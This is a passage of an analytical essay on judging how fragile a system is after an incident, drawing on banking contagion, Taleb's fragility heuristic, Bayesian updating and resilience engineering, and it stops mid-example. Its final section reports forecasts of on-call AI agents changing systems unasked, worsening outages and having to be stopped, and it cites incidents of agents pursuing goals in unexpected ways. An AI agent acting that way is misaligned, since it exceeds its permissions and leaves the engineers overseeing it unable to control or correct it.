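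Central banks also disagree about whether to add a single summary figure. The IMF publishes one called growth at risk. Forecasters use current financial conditions to estimate a range of possible growth rates for the economy, and report one near the bottom. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that output will shrink by more than 2 per cent, growth at risk at that level is minus 2 per cent. The figure expresses financial risk in the same units as the rest of economic policy, and officials can compare it over time. But it can worsen because shocks have become likelier, because the system has become weaker or because the forecasters have become less sure.

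Adrian and colleagues accept that growth at risk lacks the detail officials need to choose a remedy, so the IMF also monitors specific vulnerabilities. But they say these detailed indicators cannot by themselves show how severe the overall risk is or whether anyone should act. The RBA decided against combining its indicators into an index because an index could hide a threat in one part of the system. A single figure works well for deciding whether financial risk deserves attention at all, but officials need the breakdown to decide what to do about it.

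### How a survived loss uses up margin

A bank can come through a shock and be much closer to failure afterwards. Gai and Kapadia (2010), in *Contagion in financial networks*, modelled banks as a network in which each lends to some of the others. *Heterogeneity, correlations and financial contagion (2011)* gives the balance sheet for each bank in the model:

capital = loans to other banks + other assets − debts to other banks − deposits

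A bank fails when its capital falls below zero. Capital is therefore its margin, the amount that it can lose before it fails.

Suppose a bank has made four loans of 5 to other banks and holds 80 in other assets. It owes 94, so its capital is 6. One of the four borrowers defaults and the bank recovers nothing, which reduces its capital to 1. The bank is still solvent and can pay its depositors, so an observer who counts only failures would record that it survived. A second such default would take its capital to minus 4.

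The first default can make the bank much more likely to fail even if the remaining borrowers are no riskier than before. Suppose each borrower has a 2 per cent chance of defaulting in a year, independently of the others, and the bank fails if two of its four borrowers default. The bank then starts with a 0.2 per cent chance of failing that year. After the first default, a default by any of the three remaining borrowers would make it fail, so the chance rises about 25-fold, to 5.9 per cent.

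Its margin against other shocks has shrunk as well. At the start, the other assets would have had to lose more than 7.5 per cent of their value to bankrupt it. Now a loss of more than 1.25 per cent would.

When the loans are equal in size and lenders recover nothing, the general condition for failure is

share of borrowers that default > capital ÷ total lending to other banks

*Network models of financial systemic risk (2017)* presents this as a threshold rule. If a bank's capital exceeds its total lending to other banks, their defaults alone cannot make it fail. In the example, the threshold is 6 ÷ 20, or 30 per cent, and one default is 25 per cent of the borrowers. After that default, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 15, or about 7 per cent, and the next default would be 33 per cent of the remaining borrowers.

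The default has made the bank more fragile without making anyone less certain about its condition, since the loss appears in the accounts. A false rumour that a borrower was about to default would increase uncertainty without making the bank more fragile, at least until lenders acted on it. If shareholders put in another 5, the bank has capital of 6 again and can survive one default, whatever has happened to it before.

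### Robust yet fragile

A bank's weakness matters to other banks because its lenders lose money if it fails. *Systemic Interbank Network Risks in Russia (2014)* applies the model's definition of a vulnerable bank, which is one that would go bankrupt if a single one of its borrowers defaulted. A chain of failures soon dies out if each failing bank brings down fewer than one other on average, but it can spread through much of the network if the average is above one.

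Suppose a bank has capital of 4 and has lent 20 to other banks. If the loans are split equally among four banks, one default costs it 5 and it fails. If they are split among ten, each default costs it 2, so it takes three to make it fail. More links between banks therefore make contagion rarer by spreading each loss more thinly. But they also give contagion more routes, so if enough banks do fail together, the losses can reach almost every bank. Gai and Kapadia call such a system "robust-yet-fragile". They suggest that this is why the financial system's success in withstanding fairly large shocks before 2007 was a poor guide to how it would cope with the next one.

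The result also depends on which bank fails first. *Understanding Financial Contagion (2025)* reviews simulations in which a few banks have very many links and most have few. Such a network is more resilient to the failure of a random bank, but less resilient to the failure of its best-connected banks. A claim about a network's fragility should therefore specify which banks the shock hits as well as how large it is.

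The same review reports that when researchers feed data from real interbank markets into models of this type, they usually find little contagion. The model shows how a chain of defaults could work, but direct loans between banks may not be the main way crises spread. Banks that own similar assets can also harm one another by selling at the same time and driving down prices. In either case, a loss of 5 uses up 5 of a bank's capital, so the arithmetic for a single bank still holds.

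### Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers

Bear Stearns, an American investment bank, owned large amounts of mortgage-backed assets and financed much of its business with very short-term loans. In the second week of March 2008 its lenders and clients pulled out, and within days it had almost run out of cash. On 16 March JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy it. The Federal Reserve supported the purchase by financing about $30 billion of Bear Stearns's assets, and also opened a new lending programme for investment banks. On 15 September Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank that also relied on short-term loans and had invested heavily in property, filed for bankruptcy. The government had refused to put up public money and no buyer had completed a deal. Panic then spread through credit markets around the world.

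Economists still dispute whether the first rescue left the system weaker. Critics argue that it led creditors and executives to expect public money, so lenders became less careful and Lehman's managers held out for better terms. Months before Lehman failed, Vincent Reinhart, a former senior official at the Federal Reserve, called the rescue the Fed's worst policy mistake in a generation. The rescue may also have used up political margin, since the criticism that followed made it harder for officials to save a second firm.

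Defenders reply that the rescue prevented the same panic from breaking out in March. It gave other firms six months to prepare, and Lehman raised $6 billion in new capital in June. The new lending programme gave investment banks a source of emergency cash that Bear Stearns had lacked. On this view, the system was somewhat stronger in April than in early March, but not strong enough.

It is also possible that Lehman would have failed even if Bear Stearns had not. It had made its property investments before March, and house prices kept falling all summer. In that case, Bear Stearns was the first of several weak firms to fail, and its failure revealed a weakness that the others already shared. We would expect two failures in a row on any of these accounts, so the sequence doesn't show which one is correct.

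In April 2008, supervisors could have measured Lehman's capital, the size of its property holdings and the share of its funding that lenders could withdraw overnight. Those figures would have helped them judge how close Lehman was to failure without having to decide whether the rescue had been wise. They had no comparable measure of what creditors expected the government to do. The rescue probably increased uncertainty about this, because it gave nobody a rule for predicting which firm the government would save next.

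### The record of vulnerability indicators

The best evidence that vulnerabilities can give useful warning of crises comes from *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022). When credit and asset prices had both grown rapidly over three years, a country had about a 40 per cent chance of entering a financial crisis within the next three, compared with about 7 per cent in normal times. The sample covers 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 (Advisor Perspectives, *Financial Crises Are Predictable*, 2022). For business lending, these conditions were met when credit growth was in the top fifth of the whole sample and stock market returns were in the top third.

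These results count against the idea that crises come without warning, but they do not show that anyone can predict the shock that starts one, or its date. The indicators forecast moderately well whether a crisis will occur within three years. Even in the danger zone, about 60 per cent of cases were not followed by a crisis in that time. The cut-offs also come from the full sample, so a supervisor in 1980 would have had to estimate them from a much shorter record.

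An indicator can be a good warning sign and still miss most crises. Suppose countries spend a tenth of their time in the danger zone. For every 100 starting dates, we would expect a crisis to follow 4 of the 10 in the danger zone and about 6 of the 90 outside it. About 60 per cent of crises would then come without the warning, even though a country in the danger zone would face nearly six times the risk of one outside it.

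The crisis of 2007–09 is a harder test, because several central banks were already publishing regular reports on financial stability, the earliest since the 1990s and the European Central Bank since December 2004. Fell and colleagues write that the crisis exposed several blind spots, including connections within the financial system that nobody had properly detected or measured. Central banks can track only the vulnerabilities they have identified. The Federal Reserve likewise acknowledges that some vulnerabilities are hard to measure with the available data, and that new ones may emerge.

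Supervisors who see a weakness must still decide when to act. If they warn too early, they raise a false alarm and lose credibility, but if they wait too long, the crisis arrives before they act. One of the main remedies is to require banks to hold extra capital when risks are building, and in the euro area supervisors must announce an increase a year before it takes effect. This delay is the practical argument for acting on vulnerabilities before a shock, even when most warnings will not come true.

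### How calm breeds fragility

Quiet periods can weaken a financial system. Adrian and colleagues explain that when borrowing is cheap and markets are calm, growth is higher and the near-term risk of a slump is lower. But lenders and investors respond by taking more risk, which may increase the danger two or three years ahead.

Rising prices can help make a bank fragile. Suppose a bank owns assets of 100 and owes 90, so it has capital of 10. Prices rise by 10 per cent, which raises its assets to 110 and its capital to 20. The bank feels safer and borrows another 90 to buy more assets, which returns its ratio of assets to capital to ten to one. If prices then fall back to where they started, its assets are worth about 182 and it owes 180, so its capital is less than 2. If it had not borrowed more during the boom, it would still have the 10 it started with.

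This weakens an assumption behind multiplying the rate of shocks by the chance that each causes failure. The calculation works at any one moment, but over several years a low rate of shocks can raise the chance that the next one does serious harm. A supervisor might infer from a few quiet years that banks had become sturdier when they had become more fragile. Measuring capital and leverage directly avoids that mistake because it doesn't rely on counting recent shocks.

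### Fragility without probabilities

The essayist and former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb makes a stronger claim than the central banks do. Taleb, in *'Antifragility' as a mathematical idea*, argues that we can measure an item's fragility without knowing its history or statistics and without predicting rare events. All we need to find out is whether harm accelerates as stress increases. (He calls things that gain from disorder "antifragile".)

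Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, explain fragility with a coffee cup. A cup survives thousands of light knocks but breaks in one fall, so a large shock does more harm than many small ones that add up to the same force. If harm were proportional to force, daily use would already have destroyed the cup.

Financial losses can accelerate in the same way. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that one of its traders had built up enormous unauthorised positions, and it sold about $70 billion of stock index futures in three days. Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012), in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, point out that the rush to sell drove prices down, and that ten sales of $7 billion spread over weeks or months would have cost the bank far less.

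To detect this acceleration, an assessor estimates the loss under some chosen level of stress, then under slightly less and slightly more:

H = (loss under less stress + loss under more stress) ÷ 2 − loss at the midpoint

If losses rise in a straight line, H is zero. If H is positive, losses are accelerating. (The papers usually apply the formula to profits or capital, for which a negative H is the bad sign.) These invented figures show a bank before and after an incident:

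| | Loss under less stress | Loss at the midpoint | Loss under more stress | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 2 | 5 | 15 | 3.5 |
| After the incident | 3 | 8 | 40 | 13.5 |

A stress test that used only the midpoint would show the loss rising from 5 to 8, and a bank with capital of 20 would pass both times. Because H has almost quadrupled, an assessor who tracks it would notice the loss of 40 one step further out, which would bankrupt the bank. Taleb and Douady give the example of Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that got into serious difficulty soon after passing a stress test.

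Another of their examples shows why uncertainty does the most harm to a fragile system. A government expects unemployment of 9 per cent and a deficit of 200 billion. At 8 per cent the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10 per cent it would be 550 billion. If 8 and 10 per cent are equally likely, unemployment still averages 9 per cent but the deficit averages 312.5 billion. The extra 112.5 billion arises only because unemployment is uncertain and each additional point of it increases the deficit by more than the last. If each point added the same amount, the same uncertainty would not change the expected deficit.

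### Twelve banks and seven governments

Taleb and his IMF co-authors tried the heuristic on a stress test of 12 large, unnamed American banks. In the main scenario, the economy barely grew between 2012 and 2016. They then recalculated each bank's Tier 1 ratio, which compares its best-quality capital with its risk-weighted assets, for slightly better and slightly worse growth. Bank 1's ratio was 1.639 per cent in the main scenario, 2.835 per cent with better growth and 0.373 per cent with worse growth. The last two average 1.604, so H was −0.035, a slight sign of fragility.

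They compared two rankings by H with a ranking by the capital lost in the ordinary stress test. In each one, rank 1 is the worst. Four of the banks show how far the results can differ:

| Bank | Change in capital ratio under stress, percentage points | Rank by stress test | Rank by H, varying growth | Rank by H, varying credit growth, credit losses and income together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 2 | −13.7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
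| Bank 3 | −8.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Bank 6 | −15.1 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Bank 10 | −18.6 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The heuristic is meant to catch cases like Bank 3. It ranked in the middle of the group on the ordinary test, but its losses accelerated faster than any other bank's when growth worsened.

Bank 6 is a good reason to use H alongside the ordinary test, as Taleb and colleagues propose, rather than alone. They classify it as one of the less fragile banks, although it lost 15 percentage points of capital, more than all but one of the others. Its losses were already very large but grew at a steadier rate. If fragility means the chance of failing under a given stress, Bank 6 could easily be among the most fragile of the twelve.

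They also tested the public debt of seven countries, with growth 2 percentage points a year lower than forecast. In all seven, each further drop in growth added more debt than the last. In one country, the weaker growth raised public debt by 34.5 per cent of national income. Lowering growth by two further steps added another 83.6 percentage points, while raising it by two steps removed only 68.7. A finance minister unsure about growth would therefore do better to plan for more debt than the central forecast implies.

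Neither exercise tested whether H predicts failures. The paper came out in 2012, when most of the five-year scenario still lay ahead, so it could not compare its ranking with how the banks later fared. Taleb and Douady assert that the heuristic outperforms stress tests and other standard risk measures. They support this with mathematics and examples such as Dexia, but they do not systematically compare results.

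### What the heuristic still needs

For the American banks, the losses in the formula came from an existing stress-testing model, which estimated statistically how a recession affects lending, income and bad debts. Taleb and colleagues argue that a faulty model can still reveal accelerating losses, just as an inaccurate tape measure can still show that a child is growing. This holds under certain conditions, one of which is that the model's errors all run in the same direction. An incident can break that condition by changing how the system responds to stress. A model built on earlier data may then be roughly right before the incident and badly wrong afterwards, so comparing the values of H from before and after would be misleading.

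The assessor also has to choose the range of stress to test. Suppose losses are 3, 8 and 13 at the first three levels of stress and 100 at the fourth. If the assessor tests only the first three levels, H is zero because those losses rise evenly, and the test misses the jump. In the American test, H for Bank 2 was about −0.1 when growth varied by one step, and about −12 when credit growth, credit losses and income all varied by two steps. Taleb and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise with different ranges, but acknowledge that there is no obvious rule for when to stop.

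Choosing a scenario also brings probabilities back in. The main scenario for the banks had about a 4 per cent chance of occurring, judging by historical data, and each country's growth steps came from its record between 1981 and 2010. An assessor could choose the stresses by judgement instead, and the arithmetic would still work. But a finding that losses accelerate matters less if the stress is extremely unlikely than if it is common, so the assessor would still need at least a rough idea of probability.

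The heuristic can even give the wrong sign once a system is close to breaking. If harm is measured by the averaged chance of failure, the nuclear component with a median capacity of 0.9g has a chance of about 0.02, 0.5 and 3 per cent at 0.2g, 0.3g and 0.4g, and H is about 1 percentage point. If damage cut the median capacity to 0.2g, the chances would be about 50, 83 and 95 per cent, and H would be about −10 percentage points. H would be negative even though the component was far weaker, because a chance of failure cannot rise above 100 per cent and the curve has to flatten. Taleb and Douady limit their claim about accelerating harm to stresses below the breaking point, so an assessor applying that limit after an incident needs some idea of where the breaking point now is.

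Taleb and Douady also state that the heuristic cannot detect a variable that the model leaves out. A bank's loss model might cover recessions and bad debts in detail but omit the chance that depositors will all withdraw their money in one day. Varying the severity of the recession would not reveal that weakness. The heuristic therefore works without forecasting shocks, but someone must still know which kinds of stress could break the system.

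## The Bayesian objection: an incident is evidence, and one probability is enough

The discovery of the hole in the Davis-Besse reactor's lid changed the estimated risk, although the lid itself stayed the same. Bayesians treat a probability as an expression of what someone knows, and they think incidents, like this discovery, mostly provide evidence about strengths and weaknesses that already existed. They use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to revise the probability of disaster, and they think a decision-maker needs only the revised probability.

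### Good news and bad news

People often draw opposite conclusions from the same incident. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) notes that some saw the accident at Three Mile Island as proof that nuclear power was dangerous, while others saw safety features working as intended.

*The Analysis of Accident Precursors and Near Misses* (Bier and Mosleh, 1990) explains that a precursor can be good or bad news. It is one more upset, which suggests that upsets are common, but also one more success for the defences that held, which suggests that they are reliable.

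Suppose two plants have each installed a new backup cooling system. Engineers put its chance of failing in an upset at 1 in 10, with about as much confidence as if they had seen one failure in ten trials. Each plant then has one upset during the year, and the backup works. That success lowers its estimated chance of failing to 1 in 11, but the effect on the overall risk differs:

| | Plant with frequent upsets | Plant with rare upsets |
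|---|---|---|
| Upsets on record before | 10 in 10 years | 1 in 20 years |
| Estimated rate of disaster before | Once in 10 years | Once in 200 years |
| Upsets on record after | 11 in 11 years | 2 in 21 years |
| Estimated rate of disaster after | Once in 11 years | Once in about 115 years |

The upset was no surprise at the first plant, so the main new information is that the backup worked. At the second, the upset nearly doubles the estimated rate of upsets, which easily outweighs the good evidence from the backup's success. These estimates changed even though neither plant became weaker or stronger.

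A success is weaker evidence of safety if the test was easy. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) points out that a safety system's chance of failing generally differs between normal conditions and an accident. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes pilots who brought a Boeing 737 down in a steep, fast "slam dunk" approach to a relatively short runway. The approach had worked before, but this time the aircraft stopped near a petrol station. Investigators thought a longer runway would probably have prevented the accident. The earlier successes were evidence about such approaches in general, but only weak evidence about one with so little room to spare.

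A Bayesian can give less weight to success on an easy test. But deciding how much less requires estimating how the chance of failure rises with the severity of the test, which is what a fragility curve describes.

### The argument for a single probability

Bayesians can accept that incidents do damage. If an earthquake cracks a building's columns, the cracks are part of the evidence, and the revised probability of collapse should reflect them.

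The scores that nuclear analysts give to precursors already have this form, because they are conditional probabilities. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) gives the formula for a plant with broken or weakened equipment:

conditional probability of core damage = 1 − e^(−F × T)

F is the yearly frequency of core damage with the equipment in that condition, and T is how long the condition lasts, in years.

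Analysts can combine such scores into an estimate for a whole industry. Wheatley and colleagues add up the conditional probabilities of all recorded precursors and divide by the years of reactor operation. For example, ten events with a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage and one with a 1 in 100 chance add up to 0.02 expected accidents. Over 1,000 reactor-years, the rate is 2 in 100,000 per reactor-year, even if no accident happened.

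They would treat actual accidents in the same way. The NRC scored Three Mile Island as 1 because its core melted, but they say this overcounts the accident, since the relief valve that stuck open could have closed. Conversely, a simple count of accidents would give no weight to Fukushima Daini, although it came very close to having one. The 2011 tsunami flooded Daini along with its neighbour Fukushima Daiichi, but one of Daini's four external power lines survived, and skilled management kept the reactors from melting.

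Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues (1984) report in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* that the programme had found about 230 potentially significant precursors in American operating records from 1969 to 1981. The method drew criticism early on. Reviewers of the programme's previous report had objected that it mixed actual statistics with conditional probabilities and gave no estimate of uncertainty. Nuclear companies complained that the programme's standard plant models ignored features that would have made some events less serious.

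A Bayesian can answer the first complaint by treating observed frequencies and calculated probabilities as evidence about the same risk. The central argument responds to the complaint about uncertainty. Suppose someone has to rely on one of two systems during a single shock, and failure would do equal harm either way. Engineers know that one fails 5 per cent of the time. The other is equally likely to be a sound system that never fails or a weak one that fails 10 per cent of the time, and nobody can find out which before the shock. Both choices carry a 5 per cent chance of failure, so paying extra for the better-understood system would bring no benefit.

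The argument is attractive for AI because serious incidents are still few and evidence comes in many forms. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) discuss Bayesian networks, which set out how the chance of one event depends on others. Assessors can update such a network with evidence from capability tests, staged attacks and observed incidents. But Jackson and colleagues say that experts struggle to supply reliable numbers for these models, and that the field has not agreed on the best methods.

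### Damage, or a weakness that was there all along

The Bayesian case is stronger when we ask what a series of failures can prove. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) examines the same problem in the job market, where people who have been unemployed are often more likely to be unemployed again. Losing a job might harm their later prospects, for example because they miss out on work experience. Or they might have been at higher risk from the start, for reasons researchers have not measured.

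A system that has failed can be more likely to fail again than one that has not, for two reasons. One is state dependence, in which the failure itself changes the chance of the next one. The other is heterogeneity, in which some systems are weaker than others and the failure only reveals that this one was weak all along.

Greenwood and Yule (1920) ran into this problem in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, which studied repeated accidents and repeated attacks of disease. Coly, Yao and colleagues (2016) explain in *Distributions to model overdispersed count data* that Greenwood and Yule's model gave people different levels of risk, whereas Eggenberger and Pólya assumed in 1923 that one case leads to others. William Feller pointed out in 1943 that the two models produce the same distribution. A table of how many workers had no accidents,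 one or two therefore cannot establish whether one accident makes another more likely.

In Pólya's urn model, the two explanations can match on the order of events as well as the totals. The urn starts with 1 red ball and 9 white balls. At each shock, we draw a ball at random and put it back with another of the same colour. A red ball means that the system fails, so the first shock has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a failure. If it does, the urn holds 2 red balls out of 11, and the chance that the next shock also causes a failure is 2/11, or about 18 per cent. In this model, each failure damages the system and each survival strengthens it a little.

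Now take a system that never changes. It has a fixed chance of failing, but nobody knows what that chance is. An assessor's beliefs about it follow a Beta(1,9) distribution, a curve over the possible values that has an average of 1/10 and favours low values over high ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance of failure at the next shock as

(1 + failures so far) ÷ (10 + shocks so far)

After one failure in one shock, that is also 2/11. The same expression gives the share of red balls in the urn, so the two models agree after any history. Both models give a failure, a survival and another failure, in that order, a probability of 1/10 × 9/11 × 2/12, or about 1.4 per cent. Any other order of two failures and one survival has the same probability.

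*A Polya Contagion Model for Networks* (2017) states the general result that the order of events doesn't affect the probability of a sequence, and that the share of red balls settles over time at a level that varies from urn to urn. For an urn that starts with 1 red ball and 9 white balls, those levels follow the Beta(1,9) distribution. Even with a million complete histories, we therefore couldn't tell whether failures had done damage. A Bayesian can reasonably ask why anyone should care about a difference that can't be detected in any record.

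### When the order of failures helps

The exact match depends on the special assumption that surviving a shock strengthens a system as much as failing weakens it. Organisations sometimes learn from shocks they survive, but a concrete column does not get stronger each time it gets through an earthquake without cracking.

Heckman describes an urn in which failures add red balls and survivals add nothing. If the urn again starts with 1 red ball and 9 white ones, and each failure adds one red ball, the chance of a survival then a failure is 9/10 × 1/10, or 9 per cent. The chance of a failure then a survival is 1/10 × 9/11, or about 8.2 per cent. A system with a fixed chance of failing would produce the two orders equally often, so researchers could detect this kind of damage with enough individual histories. Heckman credits Bates and Neyman (1951) with showing that researchers need such histories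 to separate the explanations, after earlier attempts to do so from counts alone had failed.

But the order of failures can also mislead. In another of Heckman's urns, someone replaces a random selection of the balls after every draw, whatever colour was drawn. If a system's condition drifts in the same way, its failures cluster in weak periods without causing one another. An AI service that its developer keeps updating could behave like this. A failure on Monday would then be good evidence about Tuesday but poor evidence about the following year.

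Damage and prior weakness can also occur together. When Heckman applied his method to the employment of married women, he found that past work made later work more likely for women past their childbearing years, even after he allowed for differences between them. Methods that handle those differences badly "dramatically overstate" the effect. An analyst who treats every repeated failure as a sign of damage is likely to overstate the damage in the same way.

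### What would a repair achieve?

The two explanations predict different chances of failure after a repair. Suppose a system has failed once and engineers restore it exactly to its earlier condition. In Pólya's urn, this means removing the added red ball, which returns the chance of failure to 1/10. If the system has a fixed weakness, there is no damage to undo, so the chance stays at 2/11.

An experimenter could also pick systems at random and force them to fail:

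| | Failures do damage (Pólya's urn) | Weakness is fixed but unknown (Beta(1,9)) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure at the first shock | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Chance of failure after one natural failure | 2/11 | 2/11 |
| The same, after engineers restore the earlier condition | 1/10 | 2/11 |
| Chance of failure after one forced failure | 2/11 | 1/10 |

A forced failure is no evidence that a system was already weak, because the experimenter would have made a strong system fail too. If systems that were forced to fail then fail more often than untouched ones, the forced failure must have changed them. This experiment is hard to run on nuclear plants but much easier with AI agents, because researchers can start with identical copies and make only some of them fail.

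Whether a spell of unemployment has a lasting effect matters for policy. Heckman cites Edmund Phelps, who argued in 1972 that short-term measures against unemployment also reduce it in the long run, because people who keep their jobs continue to gain experience. Cripps and Tarling assumed in 1974 that a spell of unemployment has no lasting effect, and in their model the same measures do not reduce long-term unemployment.

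*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2010) describes two friends, Joey and Ian, who both jump off a bridge. Restraining Joey will tend to keep Ian off the bridge if Ian was copying him, but not if they jumped because they are alike. The paper proves that observation alone cannot generally separate the two cases. Researchers also need either strong assumptions or enough knowledge of the people to rule out a hidden similarity.

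Bayesians have a good argument that the final decision does not need a separate fragility score. Jackson and colleagues note that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed do-calculus, a mathematical method for predicting the effects of deliberate interventions. An assessor can use it to calculate and compare the probabilities of disaster if the company repairs the system, replaces it or does nothing.

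I find this reply persuasive about the final comparison, but it gives up the idea that the updated probability is enough by itself.

Engineers cannot tell from a probability of 2/11 whether a repair would lower it to 1/10 or leave it unchanged. To calculate that, they have to separate the incident's effect on the system from what they learned about the system.

### Twenty shocks instead of one

The two systems are equally risky for a single shock, but not for a series of shocks. The system that fails 5 per cent of the time has a 0.95²⁰ chance of surviving 20 independent shocks, or about 36 per cent. The uncertain system is equally likely to be sound or weak. If it is sound, it survives all 20 shocks, and if it is weak, it has a 0.9²⁰ chance of doing so, or about 12 per cent. Its overall chance of survival is the average of the two, about 56 per cent.

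The uncertain system does better because its failures are concentrated in the half of cases where it is weak. Each survival is evidence that it is sound. After ten survivals, its chance of failing at the next shock has fallen from 5 per cent to about 2.6 per cent, while the well-understood system's chance is still 5 per cent.

The best response also differs. Suppose a failure at any point in the 20 shocks costs 100, a repair that makes either system completely safe costs 20, and an inspection that reveals whether a system is weak costs 1.

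| Expected cost | Known to fail 5% of the time | Equally likely to fail 0% or 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 64 | 44 |
| Repair at once | 20 | 20 |
| Inspect, then repair if weak | 21 | 11 |

Inspecting the first system wastes money because engineers already know what they would find. Inspecting the second saves the cost of a repair half the time. A manager who knew only that each system had a 5 per cent chance of failing at the next shock could not tell which one to inspect.

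*On the Treatment of Uncertainty and Variability in Making Decisions About Risk* (Bier and Lin, 2013) emphasises that lack of knowledge can also make risks at different facilities depend on one another, and that this can affect whether a technology's risk is acceptable. Suppose a company runs 20 copies of a system and each meets one shock. Each copy might have a known 5 per cent chance of failing, or all the copies might share an unknown chance that is equally likely to be 0 or 10 per cent. We would expect one failure on average in both cases, but the chance of four or more failures is about 1.6 per cent when the chance is known and 6.6 per cent when it is unknown and shared. This is a serious concern for AI companies, which may run many copies of one model with the same hidden flaw.

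A July 1991 letter to NRC chairman Ivan Selin discussed decisions that relied on the final figure from a risk model (NRC, 1991). The letter called the uncertainty in that figure "just as important a number as the probability itself" and recommended using both, along with considering the consequences of a wrong decision.

A Bayesian could accept the recommendation about consequences and still reject a general rule that uncertainty is bad. Uncertainty improved the odds of surviving 20 shocks and made an inspection worthwhile, but it also increased the chance of several failures at once. Because its effect depends on the decision, a Bayesian assessor has to keep the full distribution of possible failure probabilities rather than just the average.

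### Does damage make the future harder to predict?

An incident might make a system more fragile while leaving the future just as predictable as before, depending on what someone is trying to predict.

The timing of shocks can be independent of the incident, as when aftershocks follow an earthquake whether or not it damaged a building. In other cases, shocks respond to the incident. Attackers who learn of a successful break-in may try the same method again, and depositors who hear that a bank has lost money may withdraw their savings. An assessor then has to revise both the rate of shocks and the chance that each one causes failure.

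Damage can make a component's chance of failure more uncertain without making its strength more uncertain. In the engineers' worked example, damage halved a nuclear component's capacity but left βU, their uncertainty about that capacity, at 0.35, so they still knew its strength to within the same factor. But the range of failure chances at a given shock widened. At 0.3g, the gap between the middle curve and the 95 per cent curve grew from less than 2 percentage points to about 70. Anyone who says that the uncertainty is unchanged should specify whether they mean uncertainty about strength or about the chance of failure.

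The claim fails for the outcome of the next shock. The same damage raised the component's averaged chance of failure from 0.5 to 17 per cent. A forecaster who predicted survival would have been wrong about once in 200 times before the damage, and about once in six times afterwards. Entropy measures this kind of unpredictability in bits:

entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

where p is the chance of failure. Entropy is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 for a fair coin toss. Here it rises from about 0.05 to 0.66 bits, although no one has become less sure of the component's strength.

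Further damage would eventually make the outcome easier to predict again, because entropy peaks when the chance of failure is 50 per cent and falls back to about 0.05 bits at 99.5 per cent. A component that will almost certainly break is as predictable as one that will almost certainly hold, so predictability is a poor measure of safety.

An incident can improve forecasts even when the risk model already includes the accident sequence it reveals. The National Academy of Engineering notes that if two faults occur together more often than a model predicts, the model's assumption that they are independent may be wrong. In *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process*, Maggio, Groen and colleagues similarly argue for studying space shuttle anomalies because they show which failure mechanisms are actually at work, whereas risk models often rely on historical or generic failure statistics.

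People can learn too much from an incident as well as too little. The National Academy of Engineering warns of hindsight bias, which leads people to believe after an accident that it had always been likely. Writing down a risk estimate before an incident gives some protection against this, because the assessor then revises a recorded figure rather than a remembered one.

What investigators learn can also lead to changes in the system. Wheatley and colleagues attribute the roughly hundredfold fall in estimated core damage frequency after Three Mile Island to refits and lessons from the NRC's action plan. This is state dependence in the opposite direction, because one plant's failure led to changes that made later failures at other plants less likely.

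## The resilience engineers' objection: fragility depends on how people respond

Resilience engineers argue that a system's fragility after an incident depends largely on what people do next, so no single score can describe it. They start from cases like Three Mile Island, where every other American reactor would have stayed as weak as before if regulators and operators had changed nothing.

### Combinations that nobody listed

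The sociologist Charles Perrow studied Three Mile Island and concluded in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have disasters however carefully people run them. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that faults in separate parts can combine in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't follow at the time. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Perrow doubted that extra safety devices would solve the problem, because each device is another part that can fail or mislead the operators.

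Richard Cook, a physician, makes a similar case in *How Complex Systems Fail*. A hospital or a power grid has so many layers of defence that a catastrophe takes several small faults at once. Some faults are always present, because removing them all would cost too much and because it is hard to predict which ones will matter. Complex systems are therefore always partly broken, which Cook calls running in "degraded mode". They keep going because they have backups and because staff work around the faults. For example, staff move vulnerable parts away from danger and prepare ways to retreat if something goes wrong.

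Air travel fits this description. The Enterprise's *BYU study* reports research finding that pilots or crew make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 per cent of commercial flights. Almost all of those flights land safely.

The NRC's precursor programme addresses part of this objection by scoring overlapping faults together, but only faults that its plant models include. Staff and equipment also change constantly, so an estimate made in January may not describe the plant when a shock occurs in June.

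Degraded mode also makes it harder to tell new damage from old weakness. Investigators will nearly always find faults after a near miss, and unless someone recorded the system's condition beforehand, they can't tell which ones are new.

Cook's treatise offers general propositions and no measurements. Its warning that catastrophe is "always just around the corner" applies to every complex system, so it doesn't help anyone choose between two of them. Complexity also doesn't determine the accident rate. Airlines run very complex operations, yet *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) describes American commercial aviation as safer than it had ever been.

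### AI agents on call

Software companies keep engineers on call to deal with outages. The entrepreneur Boris Tane has proposed giving this job to AI agents, which would call an engineer only when they could not solve a problem themselves. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects some companies to try this and the agents to fix many outages, but worries about the outages that are too difficult for them.

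To fix anything, the agents need permission to change the system without asking. If they misunderstand a fault, their changes may make it worse, and they may then try again. Engineers who step in later have to deal with both the original fault and everything the agents have changed, and they might have to stop agents that are still making changes. Hochstein doesn't expect better models to be easier to predict, and points to the security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents pursued their goals in ways nobody would expect of a colleague.

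This is a forecast, and Tane expects agents to hand difficult problems over with the evidence already gathered. That works only if an agent can recognise in time that it is out of its depth. If it can't, the service may become sturdier against ordinary faults and more fragile against rare ones, and an average would hide the change. Suppose a company has 99 ordinary outages and one very difficult one each year:

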